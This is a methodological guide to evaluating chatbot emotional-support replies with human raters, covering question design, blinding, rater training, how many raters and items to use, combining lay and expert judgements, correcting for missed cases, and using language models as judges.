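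### One vague question, rewritten

Raters asked "Is it empathetic?" must each decide whether to report a feeling, describe the text or make a prediction. Four narrower questions can separate these three kinds of answer.

| Question | Who answers | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| If you had sent this message, how understood would this reply make you feel? | Untrained lay raters | From 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely) |
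| Does the reply state as fact what the sister feels or why she stayed away? If so, copy the words. | Raters trained in the definition | Yes or no |
| If yes, how far does it go? | The same trained raters | 1: says so once in passing. 2: makes it a main point. 3: advises the woman to act on it |
| How will this reply affect the chance that she contacts her sister in the next month? | Family therapists | Lowers it, no effect, raises it, or can't tell, with a reason |

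The first question asks lay raters how they would likely react themselves. The Perceived Empathy framework asks how "the discloser" would feel, which invites raters to guess about a stranger. If researchers can reach the woman herself, they should ask her as well.

The second question needs a definition with examples of what counts and what doesn't. "Someone who cared would have been there" counts, because it treats the sister's indifference as settled. "I can see why it felt that way" doesn't count, and neither does "maybe she couldn't face it", which is presented as a guess. Raters should be asked to copy the words that count, so that researchers can check their answers. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) similarly defined ten tactics that a reader can find in a text, such as paraphrasing or offering advice, and had raters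 mark the phrases that expressed each one.

If raters were asked instead whether the reply is too hard on the sister, they would apply their own idea of what is too hard. Research led by Aparna Balagopalan found that people label the same things differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether something breaks a rule based on those facts. Researchers who want both judgements should ask both questions.

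Every point on the severity scale has to be consistent with a "yes" answer, which wasn't true of the lowest level in the rubric for *What Users Cannot See*. The points should also describe the text, because a scale from "mild" to "severe" would again leave each rater to apply a private standard.

The last question requires a forecast. Therapists rarely find out what happened to the strangers whose messages they rate, so "can't tell" is a reasonable answer, and the reasons they give may be more useful than the totals. The question also leaves open whether contact would be good. If the sister had been violent, a therapist might be glad that the reply made contact less likely.

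Suppose the chatbot's reply averages 4.3 on the first question, the trained raters answer "yes" to the second and give a 2 for severity, and most of the therapists think the reply lowers the chance of contact. The lay and expert answers are consistent. People would feel understood by the reply, even though it treats a guess as fact and may keep two sisters apart. A single empathy score of about 3 would have hidden that.

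### Hiding who wrote the reply

Labeling a reply as AI-written lowers its empathy ratings, so both groups need the same information about who wrote each reply. In most studies that means removing names and logos, showing the replies in random order, and not saying which system or instructions produced each one.

Style can still reveal whether a person or a model wrote a reply. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that language models' replies tend to follow a template. They usually paraphrase the person's message and validate their feelings, perhaps after a line of sympathy, then move on to advice, information or more paraphrasing. In the first of two studies, 88% to 92% of each model's replies followed this template, compared with 61% of human writers' replies. None of the models' replies mentioned a similar personal experience, but 17% of the human writers mentioned one. In the second study,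 which used popular Reddit comments, 68% of the human replies did. A rater who reads "I lost my mum last year too" will probably guess that a person wrote it.

Editing such lines out would change the reply that raters are meant to judge. Researchers can instead choose a set in which some human replies follow the template and some AI replies don't, which makes style a less reliable clue. The replies will then be less typical of how people and AI systems write. Researchers can also ask raters at the end who they think wrote each reply. The guesses help researchers check whether the blinding worked, though raters may guess "AI" because they dislike a reply.

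Blinding raters to the source of a reply is wrong for some claims. A study of whether people feel understood by a chatbot should tell every rater, lay and expert, that an AI wrote the replies, because people who use chatbots know that they are talking to one.

### Training raters without changing their minds

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) showed how strongly instructions can affect agreement. The researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups and asked every group to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

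| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The low kappa in the first group is acceptable because the question asked for personal opinions. Röttger and colleagues call this approach *descriptive*. The detailed guidelines were *prescriptive*: they told people to apply one standard regardless of their own opinion of it. A short definition made almost no difference, and people who received it seem to have kept using their own views. Adding a one-sentence definition of empathy to a survey would probably have much the same result.

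The second and third questions in the table are prescriptive, so raters need a full guide, worked examples that include borderline cases, and a practice batch with feedback. It is less clear how much training is enough. Lend an Ear's crowdworkers saw examples of each quality, and their kappas with the experts ranged from 0.12 to 0.43. EPITOME's crowdworkers had up to an hour of training with feedback, and theirs were 0.37, 0.51 and 0.70.

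The paper that reports those figures concludes that training had not closed the gap with experts. This holds for the question about exploring the person's experiences, but on EPITOME's other two questions, a single trained crowdworker agreed with the experts' middle score at least as well as the experts agreed with each other. The frameworks also used different conversations and scales, so the comparison is only weak evidence that an hour of training with feedback helps more than a few examples.

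The first question is descriptive, and training can make raters worse at answering it. A rater who has just learned that good supporters validate before they advise may mark down a blunt, practical reply that they would have welcomed before the training. People pick up such lessons quickly. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, one group watched two videos on empathic communication, lasting 92 seconds in total, and then gave much less unsolicited advice than people who had no coaching, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. They were writing replies, so the experiment doesn't show that their judgement of other people's replies changed, but it would be risky to assume that it didn't.

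Lay raters trained this way could become weak experts. They would know the rules but lack the experience to handle cases the rules don't cover, and they would no longer react as the public does. Their scores couldn't support a claim about what counsellors think or what ordinary people feel. For the felt-response question, then, training should cover only how to use the form, and any practice items should come without correct answers.

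Ideally, different people should answer the descriptive and prescriptive questions. If the researchers can afford only one lay group, they should collect all its felt responses before training it. They can also measure the effect of the training by giving it to a random half of the lay raters and asking both halves how understood the same replies would make them feel. If the trained half gives lower scores to replies that blame the sister, the training has changed their reactions, and only the untrained half's answers should count as the public's.

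## Deciding how many raters and how many items

After writing the questions, researchers have to decide how many replies to test and how many people should judge each one. Suppose they want to compare two chatbots on messages like the one about the memorial, and can afford 750 ratings for each chatbot. They could ask 15 people to judge each of 50 replies, or three people to judge each of 250. The first option gives a much more dependable score for any one reply, but the second gives a better idea of which chatbot is stronger overall.

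### Where the variation in ratings comes from

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, collected data that make it easier to calculate how many raters and items a study needs. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible breakup, half written by people and half by GPT-4. After exclusions, 641 lay raters from Prolific remained, each of whom had read five randomly chosen texts. They rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement measuring overall quality was "I would be satisfied with this advice if I received it."

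Festor and colleagues then divided the variance in the scores into components, after accounting for who wrote each text and who the raters were told wrote it.

| Quality | Raters | Texts | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 28.6% | 19.1% | 52.2% |
| Detecting the friend's feelings | 27.3% | 21.5% | 51.2% |
| Sharing the friend's feelings | 32.2% | 18.8% | 49.0% |
| Wanting to help | 29.2% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

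The ICC uses the same three components. Raters who were optimistic about AI tended to give higher ratings, whoever had written the text. "Everything else" covers a person's liking for a particular text, careless clicks and passing moods. Each person rated a text only once, so nobody can separate these. Having people rate a few texts twice would help.

For all four qualities, a score depended more on who was rating than on which text they had read.

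### A dependable score for one reply

If researchers want to know how good a particular text is, the texts' component is the signal. When each text has its own set of *k* raters, the other two components are noise, and averaging divides the noise by *k*:

reliability = 0.1914 / (0.1914 + 0.8086 / k)

For overall quality, that gives 0.19 for one rating, 0.42 for three and 0.78 for fifteen. Festor and colleagues had planned for 15 ratings per text under each label because an earlier simulation study suggested that average judgements stabilise at about that number.

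If the same *k* people rate every text, a generous rater raises all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. Only the 0.5224 for "everything else" then counts as noise, and reliability rises to 0.52 for three raters and 0.85 for fifteen. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) calls noise that changes the order *relative error*. *Absolute error* also includes shifts in all the scores. A researcher looking for the ten worst replies needs to consider only relative error, but one who wants to know whether a reply scores at least 4 needs to consider absolute error, because generous raters could raise a lower score to 4.

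The Spearman–Brown formula turns this into a rule for choosing *k*. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Setting this to 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, and solving for *k* gives:

k = 3(1 − r) / r, rounded up

| Ratings | r | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters on soothing, in *What Users Cannot See* | 0.29 | 8 |
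| Psychiatrists on eight qualities pooled, from Jafari and colleagues | 0.269 | 9 |
| Lay raters on overall quality of advice, from Festor and colleagues | 0.19 | 13 |
| Lay raters on endorsement, in *What Users Cannot See* | 0.08 | 35 |

These numbers are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for soothing runs from 0.15 to 0.44, so the number of raters needed could be anything from 4 to 17. The interval for endorsement runs from just below zero, where no number of raters would be enough, to 0.19, where 13 would be.

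Researchers can estimate *r* from a pilot, as long as they allow for the estimate's uncertainty. For *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) needed crowd ratings of how creative AI-made drawings were. Their pilot with 30 drawings gave an *r* of 0.33, at which seven raters would be enough. They planned for the low end of the plausible range, 0.21, and collected 12 ratings per drawing. In the full study, the averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.80. By the same formula, seven raters would have reached only about 0.70.

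### Comparing two chatbots

To find out which chatbot writes better replies, researchers don't need a dependable score for each reply, because errors on individual replies largely cancel in the overall average. Let *N* be the number of replies from each chatbot and *K* the number of ratings per reply. The *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one, then follows in four steps:

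1. A chatbot's average depends on which of its replies happened to be in the test. This contributes a variance of 0.1914 / *N*.
2. "Everything else" varies from one rating to the next, so it contributes 0.5224 / *NK*.
3. Raters' generosity contributes nothing if each rater scores equally many replies from both chatbots, since a generous rater raises both averages by the same amount.
4. Both chatbots' averages contain these errors, so the variance of the difference is twice the sum:

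standard error = √(2 × (0.1914 / N + 0.5224 / NK))

With 750 ratings per chatbot, *NK* is always 750 and the second term never changes. The first term shrinks with every extra reply.

| Replies per chatbot | Ratings per reply | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 0.095 |
| 250 | 3 | 0.054 |
| 750 | 1 | 0.044 |

The standard errors are in standard deviations of the ratings, and one standard deviation is a little over one point on the five-point scale. A study can usually detect a difference of about twice its standard error, so the design with 250 replies could detect a gap of 0.11, while the design with 50 would need a gap of 0.19. Even unlimited ratings of the same 50 replies would only reduce the standard error to 0.087.

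The calculation depends on having 250 distinct messages. Fifty messages with five light rewordings of each would be little better than 50. If both chatbots answer the same messages, the error may be smaller than the table shows, because a message that is hard to answer well lowers both averages.

Having each person rate both chatbots also reduces error, because differences in raters' generosity cancel. If each person instead rated five replies from only one chatbot, the error with 250 replies would rise from 0.054 to 0.082.

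*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in real ratings of machine translation. Three professional translators had marked the errors in every system's translation of each of 181 documents. The researchers simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, then checked how often all the significant differences between systems in one study had the same direction in another. For the same number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. For English to German, rankings were roughly twice as stable when one translator rated every system's version of a document as when translations were assigned without restriction.

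The translators' agreement shows why this works. For English to Chinese, two translators' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of 0.29 on a single document, compared with 0.85 over all the documents they shared.

Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not carry over to people who are new to a task. They cite earlier research that needed at least 15 crowd ratings per item, but that research aimed to score each item accurately, which is harder than ranking systems. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that also favours more items, at least for some two-way comparisons with large budgets. Essay marking is similar, with students in place of chatbots and writing tasks in place of messages. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), two human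 markers and two tasks per student gave a reliability of 0.81, and adding tasks raised it.

### Measuring how opinion divides

Other recent research recommends many more ratings per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to test AI models that predict human judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic. They simulated one model whose answers followed the same pattern as people's and another with random errors mixed in, then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell the two apart reliably.

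The best number of ratings per item depended on how the models were scored. When models were scored on matching the majority vote, one or two ratings per item worked best in four of the five collections of ratings. When they were scored on how closely they reproduced the whole spread of answers, the best number was between 40 and 240. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports similar results for the average error in predicting scores, with 50 or 100 ratings per item working best in six of seven collections and a single rating in the other.

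Those simulations treated the ratings of each item as if they came from new people. In practice the same people rate many items, and someone who is lenient about one reply is probably lenient about the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. The ratings came from DICES, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and from a large set of social media comments rated for toxicity.

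Ignoring raters' identities made the results look too certain. With 5,000 ratings from DICES, the p-value for matching the majority vote was 0.019 when the researchers ignored who had rated what and 0.045 when they kept track. A smaller p-value means stronger evidence that the models differ. Tracking raters also increased the best number of ratings per item for a measure that compares whole distributions, from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the comments. The researchers didn't try more than 100, so the best number for DICES could be higher.

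These results are compatible with the advice to test more replies, because the two kinds of study treat errors differently. Suppose that 60% of people would call the memorial reply acceptable, and a model predicts exactly 60%. Three raters can only produce 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the observed share will differ from the true one by 23 percentage points on average. With 30 raters, the average difference falls to about 7 points. Differences in either direction count against the model, so with three raters per reply its correct predictions would look about 23 points off whether the study tested 50 such replies or 5,000. When researchers compare two chatbots' average scores, the high and low errors cancel, so testing more replies helps.

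Even for matching the majority vote, the best number of ratings per item on DICES was 40, though one remained best for the toxicity comments.

In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty compare the choice to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand diners who each try one meal give a good idea of the restaurant's overall quality, while 20 diners who all try the same 50 meals reveal more about particular dishes. They add that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if researchers divide them well. That figure comes from simulations where the worse model was fairly easy to spot because it had 30% noise mixed in. With 20% noise and raters tracked, the distribution measure took 2,500 ratings to reach significance on DICES, and matching the majority vote didn't reach it even with 50,000.

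A design with many ratings per item can also leave very few items. In one of the *Forest vs Tree* simulations, the best use of 500 ratings was 80 per item, or about six conversations. Six may be enough to distinguish two simulated models, but they couldn't represent the range of things people tell a chatbot about their families.

A study of emotional support may need to compare chatbots and also measure how much people disagree about individual replies. The researchers could collect three ratings for each of 250 replies, then 30 ratings for each of 25 replies chosen at random from the 250. With 30 ratings, they could tell whether a reply got a middling average because most raters were indifferent or because half found it comforting and half found it appalling.

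### When more raters don't help

Averaging can't remove an error that raters share. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), people estimated how others would judge something. Averaging more estimates improved accuracy quickly at first and then hardly at all, because people tended to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.2, the average of any number of raters is no more accurate than the average of five raters with uncorrelated errors.

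The rule for reliability suggests nine psychiatrists for ratings like those Jafari and colleagues collected, but it treats every disagreement as noise, even disagreement over principle. Suppose that half of all psychiatrists insist that a chatbot remind people it is an AI, while the other half mainly want it to be warm. If they rate a curt reply that includes the reminder and a warm reply that leaves it out, the first half gives them 4 and 2, and the second half gives them 2 and 4.

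Both replies will average somewhere near 3 with nine psychiatrists and almost exactly 3 with 900. Adding raters makes the average more precise, but nobody on the larger panel thinks the two replies are equally good.

Having raters score some replies twice can help distinguish such a split from noise. If two psychiatrists disagree about a reply and each gives it the same score both times, carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

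### A random sample or a fixed panel

Before calculating a margin of error, researchers have to decide whether the raters represent a larger group, such as all family therapists. Statisticians call raters *random* if they do, and *fixed* if the conclusion is only about those raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* makes the same distinction for AI raters. Consistency across repeated runs of one model with one prompt is not evidence about other models or prompts.

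A fixed panel suits a clinic whose own review board will decide whether to offer a chatbot to patients. A paper that reports "therapists preferred chatbot A" makes a claim about therapists in general, so it has to treat its raters as a random sample of therapists.

Suppose three family therapists each rate 200 replies from both chatbots. One scores chatbot A higher by 0.6 points on average, another by 0.3, and the third scores the two equally. The panel's average preference for A is 0.3 points, and because each therapist rated so many replies, that figure is fairly precise for these three people.

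The three therapists' average preference is a poor guide to other therapists. Their preferences have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the standard error is 0.3 / √3 = 0.17. Three numbers also give little information about how much therapists vary (only two *degrees of freedom*), so a 95% confidence interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction, compared with about 2 for a large sample. The interval runs from −0.45 to 1.05, so therapists in general might prefer either chatbot. Having the same three therapists rate 2,000 replies would barely narrow it. Ten therapists with the same average and spread would give an interval from 0.09 to 0.51.

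Unanimity among three experts is weak evidence too. If all three prefer chatbot A, the share of the profession that agrees with them could be as low as 29%. If one therapist in five holds a particular view, a panel of three will miss it about half the time, and a panel of ten about 11% of the time. These figures assume that the researchers drew the experts at random, and three colleagues from one clinic could be even less informative.

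Festor and colleagues' calculation needs a similar caution because their model allowed some raters to be more generous than others, but not to differ in how much they preferred AI-written advice. If they do differ, having each rater judge both chatbots doesn't cancel the difference, and only recruiting more raters reduces the resulting error. This error is rarely a problem with hundreds of lay raters, unless a few fast workers do most of the rating. Riley and colleagues recommend giving each rater an equal share of the work, although one of their two sets of translations gave more stable results when the shares were unequal.

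### Budgeting for expensive experts

When experts are expensive, it is usually better to hire more of them and ask less of each than to have a few rate everything. If the budget covers 300 ratings, ten therapists who rate 30 replies each will tell researchers more about therapists in general than three who rate 100 each. Every therapist should rate the same number of replies from each of the two chatbots, and all of them should rate a small shared batch so that the researchers can measure agreement.

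Each additional expert adds recruitment and training costs, but using more experts is often still better than collecting more ratings from each. Suppose each therapist costs £200 to recruit and train, plus £10 per rating. For £3,600, three therapists could provide 300 ratings in total, while ten could provide only 160. If the therapists vary as much as in the example above, the ten would still give a smaller margin of error for a claim about the profession.

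Lay ratings can stretch the budget if they predict what experts would say. The researchers collect lay scores for many replies and expert ratings for a random subset, then use the subset to correct the lay scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for dividing the money when the cheap scores come from an LLM judge, and the same arithmetic works for lay raters:

expert ratings / lay scores = √((lay price / expert price) × (correction variance / reply variance))

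The correction variance is the uncertainty left in predicting expert ratings from lay scores, and the reply variance is the variation among replies that lay scores capture. Because of the square root, when the two variances are equal, an expert who costs 25 times as much as a lay rater should supply a fifth as many ratings, so most of the money would still go to experts. In the paper's experiment, expensive labels covered 5% of the items, although the rule called for about 17%. That design still ranked systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of using expensive labels throughout.

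*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) considers any pairing of cheap, less accurate ratings with expensive, more accurate ones, and reports that the benefit depends partly on how large the cheap rater's errors are. The table uses a standard formula for this kind of two-stage sampling to show how much those errors matter. It gives the cost of matching the precision of an expert-only study, assuming that an expert rating costs £25 and a lay score, averaged over a few raters, costs £1.

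| Correlation between lay and expert scores | Cost compared with experts alone |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104% |
| 0.4 | 99% |
| 0.6 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 58% |

If lay scores correlate closely with expert scores, adding lay raters could save two fifths of the budget. *What Users Cannot See* reports a kappa of 0.41 between lay and expert averages on endorsement. If the correlation is similar, adding lay raters would save about 1%, and the researchers could just as well spend the money on another therapist.

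## Using both groups in one study

Replacing expert ratings with lay ones may save little money, but many studies need both groups. A reply can make people feel understood and still treat the woman's guess about her sister as fact. Researchers can combine the groups in three ways.

| Design | When it fits | Main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups rate the same replies on the same questions | Nobody knows yet whether the groups would rank the systems alike | Compare the gap between systems in one group with the gap in the other |
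| Lay raters rate everything and experts rate a random subset | The claim is about experts' verdicts, on more replies than experts can read | Use the lay scores to choose or adjust the expert sample |
| Experts mark defined behaviours and lay raters report how replies come across | The claim has two parts, and each group is better placed to judge one of them | Report both results and how they overlap |

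### Sharing out the work

Having both groups rate the same replies is the only design that shows directly whether they disagree. Both groups need the same question wording and the same information about who wrote each reply.

If experts can read only a subset, the lay scores can help to choose it. Suppose lay raters have scored 500 replies for endorsement, and the researchers sort these into 250 low, 150 middling and 100 high scores. Experts then read a random tenth of each group and find endorsement in 3 of 25, 6 of 15 and 7 of 10. The estimate for all 500 is:

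0.5 × 12% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 32%

The lay scores only determine which replies the experts read. If lay raters are often wrong, the estimate becomes less precise, but it isn't biased.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this method with automatic scores in place of lay ratings and human judgements in place of expert ones. They compared it with more elaborate methods that also correct the final estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a common correction:

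estimate = expert average + λ × (lay average on the other replies − lay average on the experts' subset)

If the experts read replies with unusually high lay scores, the correction lowers the experts' average. The number λ sets the strength of the correction. After Liu and colleagues sorted items into ten score groups, the best such correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% in their main tests, because the sample was already balanced. A team without a statistician can therefore use the simple version. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for calculating how many expert ratings a corrected design needs.

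Experts should read some replies that every lay rater passed, even though the lay scores on them look clear-cut. Liu and colleagues found that skipping apparently clear-cut cases could increase the error, because human judgements sometimes varied a lot where the automatic scores were confident. Lay raters who overlook endorsement could be confidently wrong in the same way.

The draw also has to be random within each score group. A sample chosen to cover the full range of endorsement, like the experts' 60 replies in *What Users Cannot See*, can't show how common endorsement is.

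Dividing the questions between the groups suits emotional support best, and *What Users Cannot See* recommends a version of it. Users report whether a reply feels helpful, and clinically informed measures record what the reply does. Researchers shouldn't average the two sets of answers or use one to correct the other, since they measure different things, but they can cross-tabulate them. If experts find endorsement in 40% of the replies that made people feel understood and in 15% of the rest, a developer who trains a chatbot on users' ratings of feeling understood may be training it to take sides.

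### Whether the winner depends on who is judging

When both groups rate the same replies, the most important test is whether the difference between systems depends on the rater group. Statisticians call this an *interaction*. For two chatbots, A and B, it is:

interaction = (lay score for A − lay score for B) − (expert score for A − expert score for B)

Suppose lay raters give chatbot A 4.2 and chatbot B 3.8, while family therapists give A 3.1 and B 3.5. The interaction is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8, and the groups prefer different chatbots. If the therapists had instead given A 3.2 and B 2.8, they would have been one point stricter than the lay raters on both chatbots, but the interaction would be zero because both groups would prefer A by 0.4.

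Pooling the ratings hides the reversal in the first case. If each group supplies half of the ratings, the chatbots tie. If lay raters supply 90%, A wins by 0.32 points. The pooled result depends on how many lay and expert raters the researchers happened to recruit.

In the fiction study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 28 trained readers chose the prompted AI's excerpt for quality 27% of the time, and 516 general readers chose it 57% of the time. If the two groups were combined, the weighting would decide whether the AI won. It would get about 55% of choices if every reader counted equally, but 42% if the two groups counted equally.

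Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting a logistic regression, which models the odds of choosing an excerpt, with terms for who wrote it, who read it and the combination of the two (the interaction). They also accounted for the tendency of one reader's choices to resemble each other. The interaction was highly significant for the prompted excerpts (p < 0.000000001). It remained significant after fine-tuning, when both groups preferred the AI, because general readers preferred it more strongly. A significant interaction can therefore mean that the groups have opposite preferences or that they share a preference but differ in its strength, and readers of a study need each group's result to tell which.

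Researchers sometimes report that a preference was significant in one group but not in the other, without testing whether the groups differ. Those two results don't show that they do. In the comparison of GPT-4 with a newspaper ethicist, only the public's preference for GPT-4 was significant, but the ethics experts' preference was just four points lower.

Interactions are also hard to detect. With two groups of equal size and similar variability, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the pooled difference, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many ratings as detecting a pooled difference of the same size. Most studies have far fewer experts than lay raters, which makes detection even harder. If the interaction is not statistically significant, the researchers should report its confidence interval, which may still include a reversal.

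Group averages can also hide individual raters with the opposite preference. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), ten raters from three groups compared an AI system's key steps for making molecules with published ones. The groups used the rating scale differently, so the researchers compared the two sources within each rater's scores. On each of the four qualities measured, at least one rater's preference went against the overall result.

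### Correcting for missed cases

Lay raters who miss endorsement can make two chatbots look more alike than they are. *What Users Cannot See* reports a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.86. If those rates held for whole replies, and chatbot A endorsed the user's account in 20% of its replies and chatbot B in 40%, lay raters would flag about 23% of A's replies and 32% of B's. The measured gap would be about 9 percentage points instead of 20.

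| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of endorsement | 20% | 40% |
| Endorsing replies that lay raters catch | 0.20 × 0.60 = 12.0% | 0.40 × 0.60 = 24.0% |
| Other replies that they wrongly report | 0.80 × 0.14 = 11.2% | 0.60 × 0.14 = 8.4% |
| Apparent rate | 23.2% | 32.4% |

A gap of 20 points shrinks to 9.2. A's rate looks slightly too high because false alarms outnumber missed cases, and B's looks too low because missed cases outnumber false alarms. When the error rates are the same for both chatbots, the measured gap is always the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's index), which is 0.46 here.

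Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula in 1978 that reverses the distortion:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For chatbot A, this gives (0.232 − 0.14) / 0.46 = 0.20, and for B (0.324 − 0.14) / 0.46 = 0.40. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the formula works only if sensitivity and specificity do not add up to 1. If they do, lay raters report endorsement equally often whether or not it is there, so their answers contain no information about it.

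The correction removes the bias but more than doubles every random error, because it divides each one by 0.46. With a lay majority's verdict on 250 replies from each chatbot, the corrected gap would be 20 points with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 37, even if the researchers knew the error rates exactly. If the experts' verdict is the standard, expert verdicts on about 53 replies from each chatbot would give an equally precise estimate.

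Researchers can only estimate the error rates, using a *calibration set* of replies that both lay raters and experts have judged. The true sensitivity here could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.75. At 0.42 the corrected gap would be 33 points, and at 0.75 it would be 15.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, along with a method for planning the calibration set. The method starts with about ten cases of each kind and uses the results to decide how to divide the rest. For a single chatbot that endorses in 20% of its replies, nearly three quarters of the calibration cases should be replies without endorsement. Most of its replies don't endorse, so an error in the false-alarm rate affects the result more than an error in the sensitivity.

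### When the correction makes things worse

Using one pair of error rates for both chatbots assumes, perhaps wrongly, that lay raters judge both equally well. Suppose chatbot B's true endorsement rate is 40%, twice A's, but its tone is more measured and lay raters catch only 30% of its endorsements. B's apparent rate is then 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.14 = 20.4%, which is lower than A's 23.2%. The shared correction gives 14% for B and 20% for A, more than doubling a gap that was already in the wrong direction.

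*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example in which an LLM judge marked answers to biology questions whose correct answers were known. The language model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers (a Youden's index of 0.09) and somewhat better on Qwen's (0.38).

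Estimating the error rates separately for each model eliminated the confident mistake but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A different correction, also fitted separately to each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, three times the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each system with a confidence interval, and weakening the claim if the index is low or differs between systems. Even if the interval for the difference in the index includes zero, the systems' error rates may still differ.

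The correction also needs reliable expert judgments. The error rates used here cover only behaviours on which the two experts in *What Users Cannot See* agreed, and lay raters may do worse on replies the experts disagreed on. If a third expert would often have disagreed with these two, the formula recovers only the rate that this pair would have reported.

The endorsing and non-endorsing replies in the calibration set must also be typical of those in the main study. Lee and colleagues show that endorsement can be more common in the calibration set without biasing the correction, as long as error rates are the same in both. But if the researchers fill the set with blatant examples of endorsement, lay raters will seem better at spotting it than they are.

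### A language model as a third rater

An LLM judge can score thousands of replies cheaply, but its scores are neither neutral nor representative of people in general. Researchers should treat it as a third rater and compare its scores with those of a named group on the question they want it to answer.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of experts and lay people. They wrote 25 requests for each of two fields, dietetics and mental health, and had two older OpenAI models answer them. In each field, ten experts (dietitians or clinical psychologists) and ten lay people chose the better answer to each request.

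| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |

Guessing would produce about 50% agreement. In their comments, experts objected to answers that could do harm, such as one that diagnosed a probable condition from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer. Szymanski and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers had tuned the model mostly on lay people's preferences.

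All the figures for GPT-4 are multiples of 4%, as they would be if each were a count out of 25 requests. The apparent benefit of telling GPT-4 to act as an expert may therefore be only one request in each field. Without that instruction, the gap between lay people and experts is larger, at four requests in dietetics and five in mental health, but it still comes from a small test with an old model as the judge.

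LLM judges of written summaries have shown the opposite pattern. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two newer models agreed much more with experts than with crowdworkers on coherence, consistency and relevance. For consistency, one model's alpha with the experts was 0.65, while the crowd's was −0.35. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) also reports closer agreement with experts, and finds that more capable judges don't close the gap between the two groups. Both papers appear to use the same collection of summaries, so they aren't fully independent. Still, researchers can't assume that an LLM judge will agree more with lay people, or with experts, on a new task.

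*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) compared its AI judge, OpenAI's o3 model, only with lay raters. It tests whether chatbots support people's control over their own lives, for instance by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. 468 people from Prolific rated 900 replies, with about five people per reply. The o3 model agreed with the average lay score more closely (alpha of 0.583) than a typical rater agreed with the average of the other raters (0.320).

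This is good evidence that o3 predicted the lay average better than one more lay rater would have. It doesn't show that o3 was right about which replies support people's control, or that educators would agree with its scores for which replies encourage learning. Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth, and call for studies with experts. When they read replies on which o3 and the raters had disagreed, they mostly favored o3's scores, but they had also written the rules o3 used for scoring.

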